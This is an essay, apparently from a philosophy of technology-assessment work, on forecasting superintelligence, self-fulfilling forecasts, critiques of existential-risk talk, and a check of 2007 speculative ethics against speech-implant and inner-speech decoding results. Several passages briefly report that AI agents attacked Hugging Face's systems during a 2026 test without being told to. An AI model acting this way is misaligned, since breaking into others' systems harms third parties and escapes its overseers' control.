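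Critics worry about how people will use Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One commenter on LessWrong expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration, even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls its position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, but readers will probably remember the surgery analogy and the 97% figure better than the qualifications.

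The surgery comparison is weakest on consent, because a patient chooses an operation, whereas a few companies or governments would choose for eight billion people with different interests. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so waiting a year makes sense for them if it lowers the risk from AI by slightly more than 0.07 percentage points. For someone with a 10% chance of dying that year, waiting would have to lower the risk by nearly ten percentage points. Bostrom recognizes this conflict and adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

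### The same numbers under different rules

These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that waiting ten years would reduce this to 2%. During the wait, 8% of the people now alive would die of other causes. As before, people would live 1,400 more years if the attempt succeeded, and 40 more years without superintelligence.

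| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Maximize the expected life-years of people now alive | Build now: about 1,330 years each, against 1,270 after waiting |
| Maximize expected value for all generations | Wait and then build, unless a future without superintelligence would be at least 98% as good |
| Jonas's priority for the bad prognosis | Build at neither date, unless not building threatens something worse |
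| Weckert and Moor's limit to credible threats | Take precautions if good evidence supports the 5%, but not if it is a guess |
| Hansson's hypothetical retrospection | Probably wait, if it is wrong to impose the risk on people who haven't agreed to it |

The last verdict is the least certain. A government that waited would have to justify its decision to the families of more than 600 million people who died, some of whom a superintelligence might have saved. It could reply that it had no right to risk everyone's life, though some of those who were dying would gladly have accepted the risk.

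Better evidence could remove some of this disagreement. If the risk of building now were 10% instead of 5%, people using the first rule would also choose to wait, because building now would give only 1,260 expected years. An assessor who can't persuade people to adopt the same rule can still look for the point at which their rules lead to the same choice.

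## Allowing for the effects of the assessment itself

A forecast about a technology, unlike a forecast of an eclipse, can affect what it predicts. Investors may fund the technology because of the forecast, or governments may ban it. An assessor therefore has to consider what readers will do with the assessment.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it helps to make it true. Moore's law is a good example. Nordmann pointed out in *If and Then* that it served the chip industry as a roadmap. A company that expected its rivals to double the number of transistors by a certain date had to plan to match them, and its equipment suppliers could work towards the same date. The forecast would still have failed if physics had not allowed smaller transistors.

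A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it helps make it false. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some countries that spent much less also had few failures, so people still disagree about how much trouble the repairs prevented.

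Forecasters can't always avoid these effects by being accurate. Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years if investors fund it and a 5% chance if they don't. Suppose also that they will fund it if a respected forecaster puts the chance at 50% or more, but not otherwise. Either 60% or 5% would then be an accurate forecast, because investors would fund the technology if she published the first figure and not if she published the second. She can't use evidence about the technology to choose between them, so by choosing one she partly decides whether the technology will exist.

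There may be no accurate figure to publish for the chance of a preventable disaster. Suppose that a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 1% chance if it acts, and that the government will act on any forecast of 10% or more. Publishing a figure of 10% or more reduces the chance to 1%, while publishing a lower figure leaves it at 40%, so no single figure is accurate. The forecaster can solve this problem by publishing both 40% if the government does nothing and 1% if it acts, which remain correct whatever the government decides.

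### Vision assessment

Some technology assessors responded to these effects by studying the forecasts themselves. *The Lessons we Learnt*, the closing chapter of John Grin and Armin Grunwald's book *Vision Assessment* (2000), outlines methods for assessing the visions that guide people as they shape their own part of society. Assessors had considered such visions before, but according to a later German chapter, also called *Vision Assessment*, they had no methods of their own for doing so, and each team borrowed whatever its members knew from the humanities and social sciences.

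Someone assessing a vision asks who promotes it and why, what it assumes, whose interests it reflects and who appears in it. The German chapter quotes a 1999 vision from the US National Science and Technology Council that control over the building blocks of matter was likely to change how almost everything is designed and made. The council was a government body, and a few months later the White House proposed a large national nanotechnology programme. The vision assumes that what scientists can do in a laboratory will become affordable in a factory. It doesn't mention people who might prefer some things to stay as they are.

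These questions can expose a weak assumption, but they can't show whether the vision will come true. Grunwald's third mode of orientation has the same limit. Assessors can also influence the visions they study. *Technology assessment of socio-technical futures* (2019) reports growing demand for assessors to help shape visions as well as judge them. In *The Enduring Quest for the Future and Its Consequences for Scientific Inquiry*, Hausstein (2020) argues that researchers who analyse possible futures influence which ones people discuss, and should take responsibility for this. For instance, even a critical report may persuade a minister that a vision is important enough to need a policy.

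### Nordmann's case against anticipation

Nordmann, who recommended vision assessment in 2007, asks in a later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, whether people need any knowledge of the future to be prepared for it. Firefighters train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant. They can prepare for this accident because it would happen in the world as we know it, where planes and power plants exist and planes have crashed before. Nobody has similar experience of a world that a new technology has transformed. Nordmann thinks that people who try to anticipate such a world may come to believe they can control a process that depends on politics and chance.

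They may also overlook what already exists. Nordmann's example is fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers because they expected the latest science to determine where energy would come from.

He also objects to calling a scenario a "possible future", because people can then only expect it, prepare for it or try to prevent it. If they treat it as a proposal, they can ask whether they want it and suggest changes. This is good advice for dealing with a company that promises a superhuman adviser to ministers. It is less helpful with warnings that machines could take power from people, because nobody proposes that. We need to know whether something companies do propose could have that result, and asking whether we would like the result won't tell us.

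Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, replies in the journal *NanoEthics* that Nordmann treats all anticipation as prediction. Urueña distinguishes four kinds:

- Predictive anticipation tries to establish what is likely to happen.
- Strategic anticipation chooses a future to reach or avoid and plans a route.
- Exploratory anticipation compares several futures to widen the choice.
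- Critical anticipation examines who produced a picture of the future and what they assumed, as vision assessment does.

Urueña accepts that prediction can create an illusion of control, and that strategic planning can too if planners treat their target as fixed. He thinks exploratory work is less likely to create this illusion, and that critical work helps to prevent it. He concludes that anticipation should begin with critical work.

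Much of this dispute is about the word "anticipation". As Urueña points out, Nordmann welcomes imagined alternatives and criticism of visions but doesn't call them by that name. They still disagree about whether people should plan for a transformed world, and Nordmann's boundary between that world and the one we know shifts as new things happen. When he wrote, nobody had experience of AI agents breaking into another company's systems during a test. Since July 2026 this has been an accident in the world as we know it, and companies can train for it much as firefighters train for a crash. An assessor who refuses to consider anything without a precedent can consider such an accident only after the first one has happened.

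### The political case against superintelligence talk

Some critics think that talk of superintelligence not only distorts planning but also helps to bring the technology about. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, O'Sullivan calls this a "manufacture of inevitability". On this account, executives say that human-level AI is coming whether we like it or not. Investors then fund it because it seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments postpone regulation to avoid holding back their own companies. The prediction becomes more likely to come true, but only because it attracted resources. Other kinds of AI research lose researchers and funds, and people stop asking whether anyone should build human-level AI. Warnings of extinction add to the effect by making the companies building the technology seem essential to keeping it safe.

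This argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't require anybody to lie. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, explain how sincere belief can have the same effect. Someone who is convinced that AI will transform the world has a strong reason to build it first, and so do rivals who believe the same. In 1993, the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge used this competition as a premise, arguing that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines. If enough people believe his conclusion, they will create the competition he assumed.

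Fisher and Severini also distinguish people who think such a transformation is inevitable from those who think it is only likely, and only if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Politicians can overlook this distinction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, published a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded that scientists and experts had called on the world to act. Fisher and Severini object that he presented the statement as the view of experts in general, although experts disagreed about whether AI would transform society at all.

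Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) trace the same statement further into policy. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated its warning in a speech to the European Parliament. The Center for AI Safety also helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for AI models. Bareis and his co-authors then used vision assessment to examine 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered the power of large technology companies or the infrastructure AI needs. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to the present conditions it would have to develop from.

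The review is a good reason to distrust those papers, but it covers only journal articles in two databases, and much of the influential writing, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, appeared elsewhere. The evidence about policy is also mixed. California's governor vetoed the bill. Bareis and colleagues say that the political ties of people such as the investor Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, but Fisher and Severini quote him dismissing people who fear AI as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists".

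Another complaint concerns the idea of existential risk itself. Grba points out that Bostrom's 2002 definition counts a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential risk. Never building superintelligence might then also be a catastrophe, so people who set out to reduce existential risk may already have a reason to want it built. Gleiberman (2023) goes further in *Effective Altruism*, arguing that transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, adopted the language of safety to make their programme respectable. She cites a 2002 strategy document in which James Hughes suggested that they would win more support if they concentrated on making new technologies safe. The document is good evidence that some transhumanists saw a political advantage in safety, but it doesn't show that people who later worried about safety were insincere.

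The critics also think that discussing superintelligence takes attention from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers who have to keep up with a computer's instructions. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, agrees that fears of malicious machines have overshadowed other dangers. But he then explores another speculative danger, that human-level AI might concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. People can therefore reject the usual story about superintelligence and still think that the future of AI deserves attention.

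### Whether an interest makes a claim false

A claim isn't false just because it serves somebody's interest. A company that sells smoke alarms, for example, profits from the true belief that houses can catch fire. Opposite claims can also each serve an interest. The claim that superintelligence is near helps a company that wants investment, and the claim that it is not near helps one that wants to avoid regulation. If serving an interest made a claim false, both of these would be false, which is impossible.

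An interest does affect how much we learn from somebody's saying something. Suppose we give a 20% chance that superintelligence is near. A company that is raising money would announce this 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were not. After the announcement, our estimate should rise only to 22%. Now suppose that another company would lose money by saying the same thing, and would say it 30% of the time if it were true and 5% if it were not. Its announcement should raise our estimate to 60%. (These figures are invented too.)

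Interests can also explain why we hear a claim so often, which is a reason not to treat repetition as evidence. But we can check arguments and published data directly. Good's 1965 argument about machines that design machines, for example, is no stronger or weaker because of who now profits from it.

O'Sullivan mostly avoids the bad inference. He concedes that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions about control, and he says the fundamental question is who benefits from the belief that such AI is coming, rather than whether it is coming. But this gives too little weight to the second question. A government that knew exactly who benefited would still need to know whether such AI was likely and dangerous before it could decide what to do about the companies.

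### The events of 2026

O'Sullivan claimed that competition rules out any genuine pause, because each company can point to a less careful rival. Defenders of the warnings can reply that companies did pause soon afterwards, in 2026. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model would reach the company's "critical" level of risk, and had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Later that month, Axios reported a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned release of the next one.

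These pauses count against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. They are weaker evidence that warnings work, because all of them came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the company might have stopped even if nobody had written about superintelligence. The August pause in work on Astra is the defenders' best evidence, since the company was acting on a danger it couldn't rule out. O'Sullivan could also point out that OpenAI made these decisions itself, without the public deliberation he wants. And Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, which is almost exactly the reasoning O'Sullivan described.

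In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress. An employees' letter has a similar title, *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees usually know more than outsiders, and those with shares in an AI company could lose a lot if it slowed down, so a request from them to slow down would be better evidence of danger than an advertisement for the company's products. But slowing down wouldn't be entirely against their interests. Andreessen complained about self-interested opportunists, executives who wanted rules to protect them from new competitors, and an agreed pace might protect a leading company's shareholders in the same way.

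On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. O'Sullivan's critics of the industry would expect an accord like this, which names a machine that doesn't exist and leaves the companies largely to police themselves. A defender can answer that an outside auditor is better than none, and that the measures could be useful for the AI systems companies already have.

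The name may matter less than Hausstein suggests in saying of struggles over the future, "You name it, you gain it." The United States and China agreed to talk without agreeing on what to call the talks. A few days before the accord, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

### What philosophical writing can take credit or blame for

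An assessment's influence on the words people use is easier to trace than its influence on their decisions. Good and Bostrom helped to give politicians the idea of a machine far more intelligent than people, and *Superintelligence* made the word familiar in Silicon Valley. Von der Leyen's speech repeated a particular warning, so we can trace that influence too, though the warning came from an organisation that campaigns on AI safety and was signed by AI researchers and executives.

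We can't trace the accord to philosophers in the same way. That would require evidence that someone involved relied on their arguments, and some reason to think the accord would otherwise have been different. Its reported measures don't depend on the orthogonality thesis or an intelligence explosion. Auditors and board committees are ordinary ways to supervise a company, and the summer's attacks were an obvious reason to want more supervision. The accord might well have contained much the same measures without Bostrom's book, though under a different name.

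This uncertainty applies to blame too. Critics who say that philosophers diverted governments from present harms have to show what governments would have done without the philosophers' influence, as do philosophers who claim credit for the pauses.

### Safeguards

The simplest way to make an assessment harder to misuse is to state the condition behind its conclusions in every summary, including the abstract, the press release and the last paragraph, because many people read nothing else. The abstract of *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, for example, calls superintelligence a "speculative prospect" and the policy context "hypothetical". It also helps to put the condition in the same sentence as the conclusion, so that nobody can quote the conclusion alone without cutting the sentence.

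| Sentence in a summary | What it leaves out | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will arrive by 2040. | Somebody has to build it | If companies keep increasing their investment, there is a 30% chance that one of them will build a superintelligence by 2040. |
| Society must prepare for superintelligence. | Society might prevent it | Governments should decide whether to allow superintelligence, and prepare in case somebody builds it anyway. |
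| Experts say AI could cause extinction. | Other experts disagree | Some AI researchers think AI could cause extinction, and others think it will never be powerful enough. |

Naming the people who would have to act also makes a technology seem less inevitable. An author who writes "three companies plan to build this" invites readers to ask whether the companies should build it, and can then describe a future in which they don't.

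Authors should say who paid for the work and whether they would gain if readers believed it. Readers can use this to decide how carefully to check the argument, though it doesn't show whether the conclusion is true. Before publication, an author can also ask someone hostile to the conclusion and someone eager to profit from it what each would do after reading only the summary. If the one eager to profit would start a company to build the technology before anyone else, a paper meant as a warning may need rewriting.

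A forecast should include the date and what the forecaster expected companies and governments to do. If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, people can then check whether somebody took the action that was supposed to prevent it, which helps them tell a successful warning from a false alarm.

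## Checking old assessments against what happened

In 2007 Nordmann listed several futures that he thought ethicists were wrong to treat as if they were coming. He recorded both the claims and his reasons for doubting them, so nineteen years later we can check his judgment, as well as that of the people he criticized, against what happened.

### A forecast of natural speech by 2020

The most precise claim on the list came from the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Nordmann explains that completely paralysed patients with implanted electrodes could spell out words on a computer by concentrating. Their speed rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, which he counts as five letters. According to the draft minutes, the devices might be about as fast as natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

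Nordmann objected that the minutes gave no argument for applying to implants the exponential growth of the computer industry, where Moore's law had held for decades. He also denied that any trend led from operating a device by concentration to communicating thoughts at the speed of speech. A thought has meaning, and according to some theories meanings exist only among people who share them. If so, scientists can't find a thought by looking inside one person's brain.

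The forecast also had an arithmetical error that anyone could have found in 2006: neither reading of "a similar rate of progress" gives 2020 as the year implants would match natural speech. People talk at about 160 words a minute, or 6,400 bits a minute at five letters a word and eight bits a letter, as in Nordmann's conversion. Going from 2 bits a minute to 40 in four years means doubling about every 11 months. If the speed had kept doubling at that pace, implants would have matched natural speech by about 2013 and reached more than 30,000 words a minute by 2020. If it had instead risen by the same number of bits each year, it would have been about four words a minute in 2020.

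### Speech implants since 2021

In 2017, *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* still described brain-computer interfaces as too limited for widespread use. According to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review, users before 2020 chose letters on a screen by moving a cursor or clicking. Several later teams built faster devices by having users try to speak and decoding the signals that the brain would normally send to the mouth and throat.

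The table compares the main results. The 2021 figures come from the review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026). The 2023 figures come from *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, which used electrodes that penetrated the brain, and from *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review that describes a system with electrodes on the brain's surface. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one man, both when he made sounds and when he only moved his face. The last column, speed multiplied by the share of words that were right, is approximate.

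| System | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Word errors | Correct words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 | 15 | 25.6% | 11 |
| 2023, penetrating electrodes | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% | 47 |
| 2023, surface electrodes | 1,024 | 78 | 25.5% | 58 |
| 2026, silent attempts | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% | 48 |
| 2026, attempts with sound | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% | 30 |

Around the forecast's target date, the fastest implant decoded handwriting movements at about 18 words a minute, a figure from Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. That is about a ninth of the speed of natural speech. The 78 words a minute reached in 2023 is about half the speed of natural speech, and it still appears to be the published record for attempted speech. The forecast is therefore at least six years late.

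Nobody knows how late it will turn out to be. The speed of implants grew by an average of about 29% a year between 2006 and 2023, and at that rate they would have matched natural speech in about 2026. But the best results since 2023 have improved accuracy, not speed. Accuracy was probably the more useful thing to improve, since a listener has to guess a lot when one word in four is wrong.

The forecast also does not cover how useful a device would be at half the speed of speech. Card and colleagues studied a man who is paralysed and has very unclear speech because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He used his implant at home for nearly two years, without researchers present, and communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute. He rated 53% of his sentences as completely correct at once, corrected another 13% himself and rated 26% as mostly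 correct. He also kept a full-time job. A forecaster who got the date wrong by decades might still have been right that the work was worth funding.

Nordmann was right that the figures from 2002 and 2006 showed no trend to extrapolate. They measured how quickly people could pick out letters, which gave no indication of whether someone would find a better method. But the prediction based on them was only about the speed of communication, and he criticized it as if it were about communicating thoughts. An implant can get close to the speed of speech without anyone discovering what a thought is. It has to recognize phonemes, the sounds that make up words, and a language model then works out which words the user probably meant.

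### Decoding words that nobody says

Nordmann and Rip thought ethicists were wasting effort on the privacy of thoughts that machines could read. In 2025 some of that problem arrived.

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people who could not speak intelligibly because of ALS or a stroke. All had electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. In one experiment, the participants tried to say seven short words, imagined saying them, heard them and read them silently. When they imagined saying a word, their brain activity looked like a weaker version of the activity when they tried to say it. For one woman, a decoder identified the imagined word 73% of the time and the attempted word 98% of the time. Guessing would have been right 14% of the time.

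Three participants then imagined whole sentences while the system decoded them in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, it got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. Two of the participants also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, and the error rate was between 26% and 54%.

In these tests people deliberately imagined words for the machine. To find out whether it could also detect words they meant to keep private, Kunz and colleagues set tasks that people often do by talking to themselves. One woman memorised three arrows, then moved a joystick in those directions. Before she moved, a decoder could identify the arrows with above-chance accuracy. It couldn't when she had only one arrow to remember or when she copied a shape made of lines, although her hand movements were similar. The signal also grew stronger when the researchers asked her to remember the arrows as words. In another task, two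 participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted.

Attempts to decode freer thinking mostly failed. When participants responded to prompts for verbal thought, such as recalling a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but its sentences were largely gibberish. Kunz told The New York Times (2025) that even decoding deliberate inner speech was a proof of concept and not good enough for conversation. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* gives a rate of 120 to 150 words a minute for decoding deliberate inner speech, which would nearly fulfil the 2006 forecast. But Kunz and colleagues say only that inner speech might make speeds close to normal speech possible, and at their error rates a fast device would produce many wrong words.

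The researchers also tested two safeguards. For implants that decode attempted speech, they trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This worked on recorded data, but they had not yet tried it in live use. For implants that decode inner speech, they added a lock that opens only when the user thinks of a keyword. In a live test with one participant, the system was right about the keyword 98.75% of the time.

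That is impressive, but a heavy user would notice the mistakes. The man in the 2026 study produced about 400 sentences on each day that he used his implant. If he had to think of a keyword before each one, an error rate of one in 80 would mean about five errors a day, including both failures to open the lock and unwanted openings. The lock also controls only what the device puts on the screen. Anyone who keeps the raw recordings could run a different decoder on them later, much as the researchers did in the counting task. The man's implant at home had a "privacy mode" that stopped the recording, which protects him better against later decoding.

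### Whether this is what the ethicists imagined

In a 2004 passage that Nordmann quotes, Moor and Weckert suggested that someone might wirelessly tap a person's brain without the person knowing. They thought that reading thoughts might be difficult but that detecting anger or sexual arousal might be fairly easy. No speech implant comes close to tapping people in secret. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes a newer implant that transmits wirelessly from a unit in the chest and has decoded imagined words from its first user. These results are preliminary, and no journal has reviewed them. Fitting the implant took a four-hour operation. The company expects it to cost $150,000 to $250,000, and the trial will include up to ten people.

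The risk is to patients who have agreed to an implant, which may pick up words they didn't intend to share. This problem is real but much narrower than the loss of privacy that ethicists imagined for everybody. Outsiders sometimes describe the results more broadly. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), whose contact address is at a company, says that recent implant studies have settled whether inner speech can be decoded. Those studies settled it only for sentences that people imagine on request, not for ordinary private thought.

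Nordmann's point about meaning explains part of this difference. The decoders find patterns that go with the sounds of words, and the words mean something only to people who know the language. Such decoders can't detect a thought that a person never puts into words. But this doesn't protect the thoughts that people do put into words. People object to hidden microphones, even though these only record sounds. Nordmann's objection was therefore a good argument against the idea that thoughts are objects in the brain, but a poor reason to dismiss worries about privacy.

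Nordmann and Rip also argued that nobody could predict how an implant would perform, because the brain adapts to it and may move functions elsewhere. Signals did drift in the 2026 study, but the software kept adjusting to them in the background, and accuracy improved over the months.

It is harder to tell whether the early ethics helped. Kunz and colleagues say that researchers and potential users had raised the concern that speech implants might pick up private inner speech. They then measured the problem and tested ways to prevent it. Someone's ethical reflection seems to have helped here, but that doesn't show that articles on nanotechnology from the 2000s had any influence. Engineers who saw their decoder respond to silent counting might have thought of a keyword lock without help from philosophers, since many phones and speakers already wait for a spoken keyword.

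An ethicist who ignored the subject in 2007 would also have had time to take it up later. The first system in the table appeared in 2021, four years before the work on inner speech, and by then it was clear where in the brain the electrodes would go and who would have them. This supports Nordmann's advice to wait, at least for technologies that develop slowly and in public.

### Molecular manufacturing and life extension

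Supporters of molecular manufacturing argued that if it could be achieved within 20 to 50 years, people had to prepare for global abundance and reorganize their economies. Nordmann thought they had confused what physics allows with what engineers can build. According to *Against nanoethics*, a post from that period on the blog Soft Machines, he wanted an academy of sciences to report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility, and a committee of historians and statisticians to examine claims that technology grows exponentially.

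As of 2026, nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described. Physicists have been able to move single atoms with the tip of a microscope since 1989, but this is far too slow to manufacture anything. However, 20 to 50 years from 2007 is 2027 to 2057, so the claim hasn't yet failed. The advice to prepare now looks worse than the claim, because people who reorganized an economy for abundance in 2007 would have been waiting for nearly twenty years.

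The claim about life extension had no clear date, so it can't be proved wrong. No treatment has stopped human ageing, and nobody has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. Nordmann does quote one dated prediction, from a 2006 *Guardian* article, that in 30 years people would have a life expectancy of 110 and would routinely use brain implants and drugs or devices to improve their memory. The article called this the most conservative of several scenarios. Life expectancy in the longest-lived countries is now about 85, so it would have to rise by about 25 years in the next ten.

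An assessor can say how the forecast is doing before its 2036 deadline, as long as they hold the final score until then. A forecast is doing badly if it can come true only through an unprecedented jump in the last third of its period.

### Holding machines responsible

The futurologist Ian Pearson and others argued that, as machines came to act more independently, criminal law would have to hold the machines themselves responsible. The premise that machines would act more independently has largely come true. AI agents now carry out long tasks without supervision, and those that attacked Hugging Face did so without being told to.

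The "then" part of the conditional has not come true. No major legal system treats an AI system as a criminal. Newport's charge of negligence after that attack, for example, is against OpenAI. In 2017 the European Parliament did ask the European Commission to consider a legal status for the most advanced robots as "electronic persons", mainly to settle who pays for damage, but in 2020 the parliament took the view that AI systems have no legal personality.

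This speculation did well on the technology but badly on the law. Nordmann complained about this kind of gap between the two. More independent machines do create a problem for the law, but whether to solve it by punishing machines is a separate question. One reason to doubt that solution is that a company could then blame its product. Early discussion may have helped lawmakers see this, in which case the speculation was useful because it helped them reject its conclusion.

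### Human-level AI by 2050

In 2006, Bostrom argued that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050. That claim now looks much stronger, but evidence from twenty years later can't fix the flaws in the argument he gave for it.

Three results from 2026 show how much the evidence has changed and why it isn't decisive. In September, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems. The best system scored about 5% when that tier appeared in July 2025, though that version included some faulty problems. Few people in 2007 would have expected such a high score, and the speed of the improvement would have surprised many in 2025.

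Research involves more than solving problems that somebody else has chosen. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", but Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

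These results are compatible, because a system can be far better than nearly everyone at problems with a definite answer and still need help deciding what is worth doing or whether a result means anything. Whether this counts as human-level AI depends on the definition, and whether the remaining weaknesses will last depends on research that nobody has done yet. There are also 24 years left until 2050. Nordmann may have been right in 2007 if "incredible" meant that nobody had good reason to expect human-level AI by then, but he was probably wrong if it meant that the chance was too small to be worth anyone's time.

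### How to score such a record

The result depends heavily on the scoring rule. The table counts the five futures above, with "machines that act independently" as the technology in the legal case.

| Rule | Speculators' score |
|---|---|
| Count only forecasts whose date has passed | 0 out of 1 |
| Count every technology that hasn't fully arrived as a failure | 0 out of 5 |
| Count every technology that is far ahead of where it was in 2007 as a success | 3 out of 5 |

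Critics will prefer the second rule and enthusiasts the third, so scorers should choose a rule before they look up the outcomes. They also have to decide what vague claims mean. "Similar to natural speech" might mean 150 words a minute or 80, and if it means 80, the forecast of 2020 was only about three years late. Undated claims should go in a separate column, because counting them as failures is unfair and leaving them out rewards people who avoid dates. The "if" and the "then" of a conditional claim are best scored separately, as the legal example shows.

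How the cases were chosen matters even more. Nordmann picked his examples to illustrate a mistake, so they are unlikely to be typical of speculative ethics. This section also left out one of his examples, the worry that genetic screening would tell more people about diseases that nobody could treat. That worry was hardly speculative, since a test for Huntington's disease was already available in the 1990s, but including it would have improved the speculators' record. A fairer sample might include every technology discussed in the first two years of the journal *NanoEthics*.

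Checking whether anyone used an early ethical assessment takes different evidence from checking whether the technology arrived. A reviewer could look for citations by engineers or lawmakers, ask them what prompted a safeguard, and find out whether teams that had never read any ethics adopted the same one. An assessment of a technology that never arrived could still score well on this measure if people used it for something else.

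Critics make predictions too. Nordmann thought that brain implants for healthy people would fail economically, because devices worn outside the body, such as data gloves, would improve sooner and cost less. So far he is right. The best speech implants are slower than talking, so a healthy person would gain nothing from one. In the same passage he doubted that anyone would soon contemplate getting a useful brain implant. If he meant patients as well, he was wrong, as the case of the man with an implant who kept his job shows. Nordmann and Rip also said that personalized medicine was many years away, which is too vague to score.

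### What five cases can show

Five cases are too few to measure how often speculation comes true. Even if all five had clearly failed, speculators who are right 45% of the time would get five failures in a row about once in 20 tries (0.55^5 ≈ 5%). The cases also aren't independent. Progress in machine learning helped produce the speech decoders, the independent agents and the mathematical results, so the three successes under the third rule are closer to one independent success than to three.

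A few cases can still refute a general claim. The workshop's forecast shows that a steep curve through two points is no reason to expect a technology to arrive on schedule. The inner speech case shows that a future can look incredible to a careful philosopher and still partly arrive within twenty years. Neither case shows that an ethicist in 2007 should have worked on mind-reading, because that depended on what the work could have achieved at the time, which nobody has measured.
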